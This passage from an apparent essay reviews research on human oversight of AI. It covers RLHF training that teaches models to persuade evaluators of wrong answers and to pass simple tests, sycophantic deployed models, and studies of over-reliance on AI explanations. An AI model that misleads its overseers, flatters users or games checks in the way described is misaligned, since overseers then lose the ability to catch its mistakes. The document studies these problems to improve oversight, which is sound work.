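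They repaired the version that used general preferences, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the cuts but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repaired only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human judging. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, because human evaluators often lack information.

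Both results fit the arithmetic above. Training improved the model's presentation when it had little chance of being right, and when it could learn to be right, it mostly learned that instead. The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but they show what can happen when true and merely plausible answers earn the same reward. Neither experiment tested the situation an overseer of a very capable planner would face, in which the model has all the relevant information and the source of the reward doesn't.

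Some evidence also comes from real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes a model less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that deployed systems have misled people as a result. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they think differs in important ways from paid annotators' ratings.

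### Whether reasons make people more careful

Requiring an explanation might help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a bad explanation gives them something to object to. Researchers have tested this by measuring over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or leaving a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate.

Many early studies used an AI that was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow the AI more often also made them more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw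 an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there.

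Explanations from language models have a similar effect. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, with or without an explanation and links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. That warning sign may not last, because the reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment became more consistent during training.

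People may also judge an explanation partly by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning, some of them flawed. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed noticed fewer errors. They were particularly bad at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill in the gaps themselves. An overseer who favours a project may therefore read a plan for it less critically than she realises.

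### Empty reasons

An explanation can persuade even when it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the requester had only a few pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if told "because I have to make copies", and 94% if given a real reason, being in a rush. But when the requester had many pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, compared with 42% for the real one.

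Researchers have since tested empty, or "placebic", explanations on users of AI. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several such studies. In one, an empty explanation raised trust in a system that recommended healthy choices as much as a real one did. In another, people were much more likely to agree with an AI classifier when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. A third found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human. So empty explanations don't always persuade, and they may persuade less when people think they come from an AI.

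The same paper reports that people solving chess puzzles did better on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. Measuring performance can therefore distinguish real explanations from empty ones even when measuring trust can't. A developer who trains a model on reader satisfaction would miss this difference.

### Making mistakes cheap to find

The photocopier results suggest that people look harder at a reason when more depends on it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, build a general account on this idea. They think people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and often accept the answer because checking isn't worth it. One can write this roughly as a rule that checking pays when

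*p* × *d* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *B* is the benefit of catching it and *c* is the effort of checking.

They tested the account with 731 people in five studies. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, after an AI that was usually right 80% of the time suggested one. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The line noticeably reduced over-reliance on large mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, but not on small and medium ones.

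The format of the explanation also affected over-reliance. A route written out as "left, up, right" was tedious to trace, and people who saw it over-relied about as much as people given no explanation. When the highlighted line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a check that always works raises average earnings by 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower.

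The inequality helps explain why explanations had so little effect in earlier experiments. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so it hardly lowers *c*. A persuasive argument may also lower the reader's estimate of *p*, which makes checking seem even less worthwhile. The value of an explanation therefore depends on whether it makes errors easier to find.

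Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, reach nearly the same conclusion from past research. They list 29 experimental results and sort them by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed explanations having this effect. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, and "lets people verify" leaves some room for judgement.

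Explanations that show people similar past cases don't fit this pattern neatly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments in which showing such cases improved people's decisions, whereas highlighting the important features did not. A similar case can't prove that the AI's answer is right, but it gives the reader some evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's argument.

### When a cheap check fails

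A quick check is not enough by itself, because it must also catch the mistakes that the particular model makes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the programming judges could run a program in seconds, but they accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained than before. This happened because *d* had fallen. The model had learned to pass simple tests, so those tests now caught few of its mistakes.

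The maze studies avoided this problem by design. Every wrong route crossed a wall, and in one version the software marked the crossing in blue. Training a model on approval does not reward it for marking its own mistakes. If the overseer always looks for wall crossings, training will favour wrong plans with other faults.

Some claims are also hard to check even when the explanation is honest. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal route through a maze doesn't show that no legal route exists. Similarly, a council can check that a proposed reservoir site gets the stated rainfall, but it can't tell from the proposal alone whether there is a better one.

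### Adding a critic

If an explanation makes people too trusting, showing them an argument for the other side might correct this. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the best evidence against the AI's answer as well as the evidence for it. In one version, they did this only when the AI was unsure. People using that version followed the AI's uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. They may have begun to doubt the AI without knowing the right answer.

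*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research which found that contrasting explanations reduce over-reliance but also make people reject more correct advice. That trade-off can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, a bad plan did twice as much harm as an explainable good plan did good, so a critic would be useful if it stopped one bad plan for every good one it blocked.

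According to the same review, debate between AIs helps judges only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Overseers of advanced planners will usually know less than the debaters, so debate may help them more than it helps people judging beer reviews. It would still do little about a flaw that neither debater can make the judge understand.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An overseer can also form her own view first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they rely on an AI, for instance by making them wait for its explanation. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. They did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that let reviewers choose their review process would probably end up with a worse one.

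Research on language models is no more encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a test of three ways to improve people's use of a model's advice. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on it.

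Forming a view first is also of limited use when the overseer couldn't have devised the plan. A council, for example, may be unable to design its own reservoir to compare with the proposed one, but it can decide before reading the proposal which facts would change its mind, and then look for them.

Showing reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict is more promising. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Having people judge those sentences and the AI judge the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

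Accuracy reached 91.3% when the people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. This evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led to over-reliance. But as people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them worse.

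### Grading the judges

Telling overseers whether each of their judgements was right may teach them how reliable an AI is on average without helping them to recognise its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues gave participants this feedback after every question. One stopped taking the AI's advice on book reviews after it led to two mistakes, while another, judging beer reviews, got several wrong on their own and then followed the AI every time.

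An organisation can also use known answers to choose its judges. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, tested them on ten arguments each and dropped those who were very inaccurate, especially those who simply agreed with the model. They cut the programming judges from 20 to 10 in a similar way. The remaining judges were still much easier to mislead after the model's training, so passing such a test doesn't protect a judge against a model that changes later.

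Known answers seem more useful for deciding which judgements to trust. Jain and colleagues could assign the right sentences to people only because they had reliable labels showing where people outperformed the AI. An overseer of long-term plans won't have many such labels. She could plant mistakes in plans and see who catches them, but those mistakes would have to resemble the ones training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at identifying a model deliberately taught to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. People who are good at catching planted mistakes could likewise miss the ones training produces.
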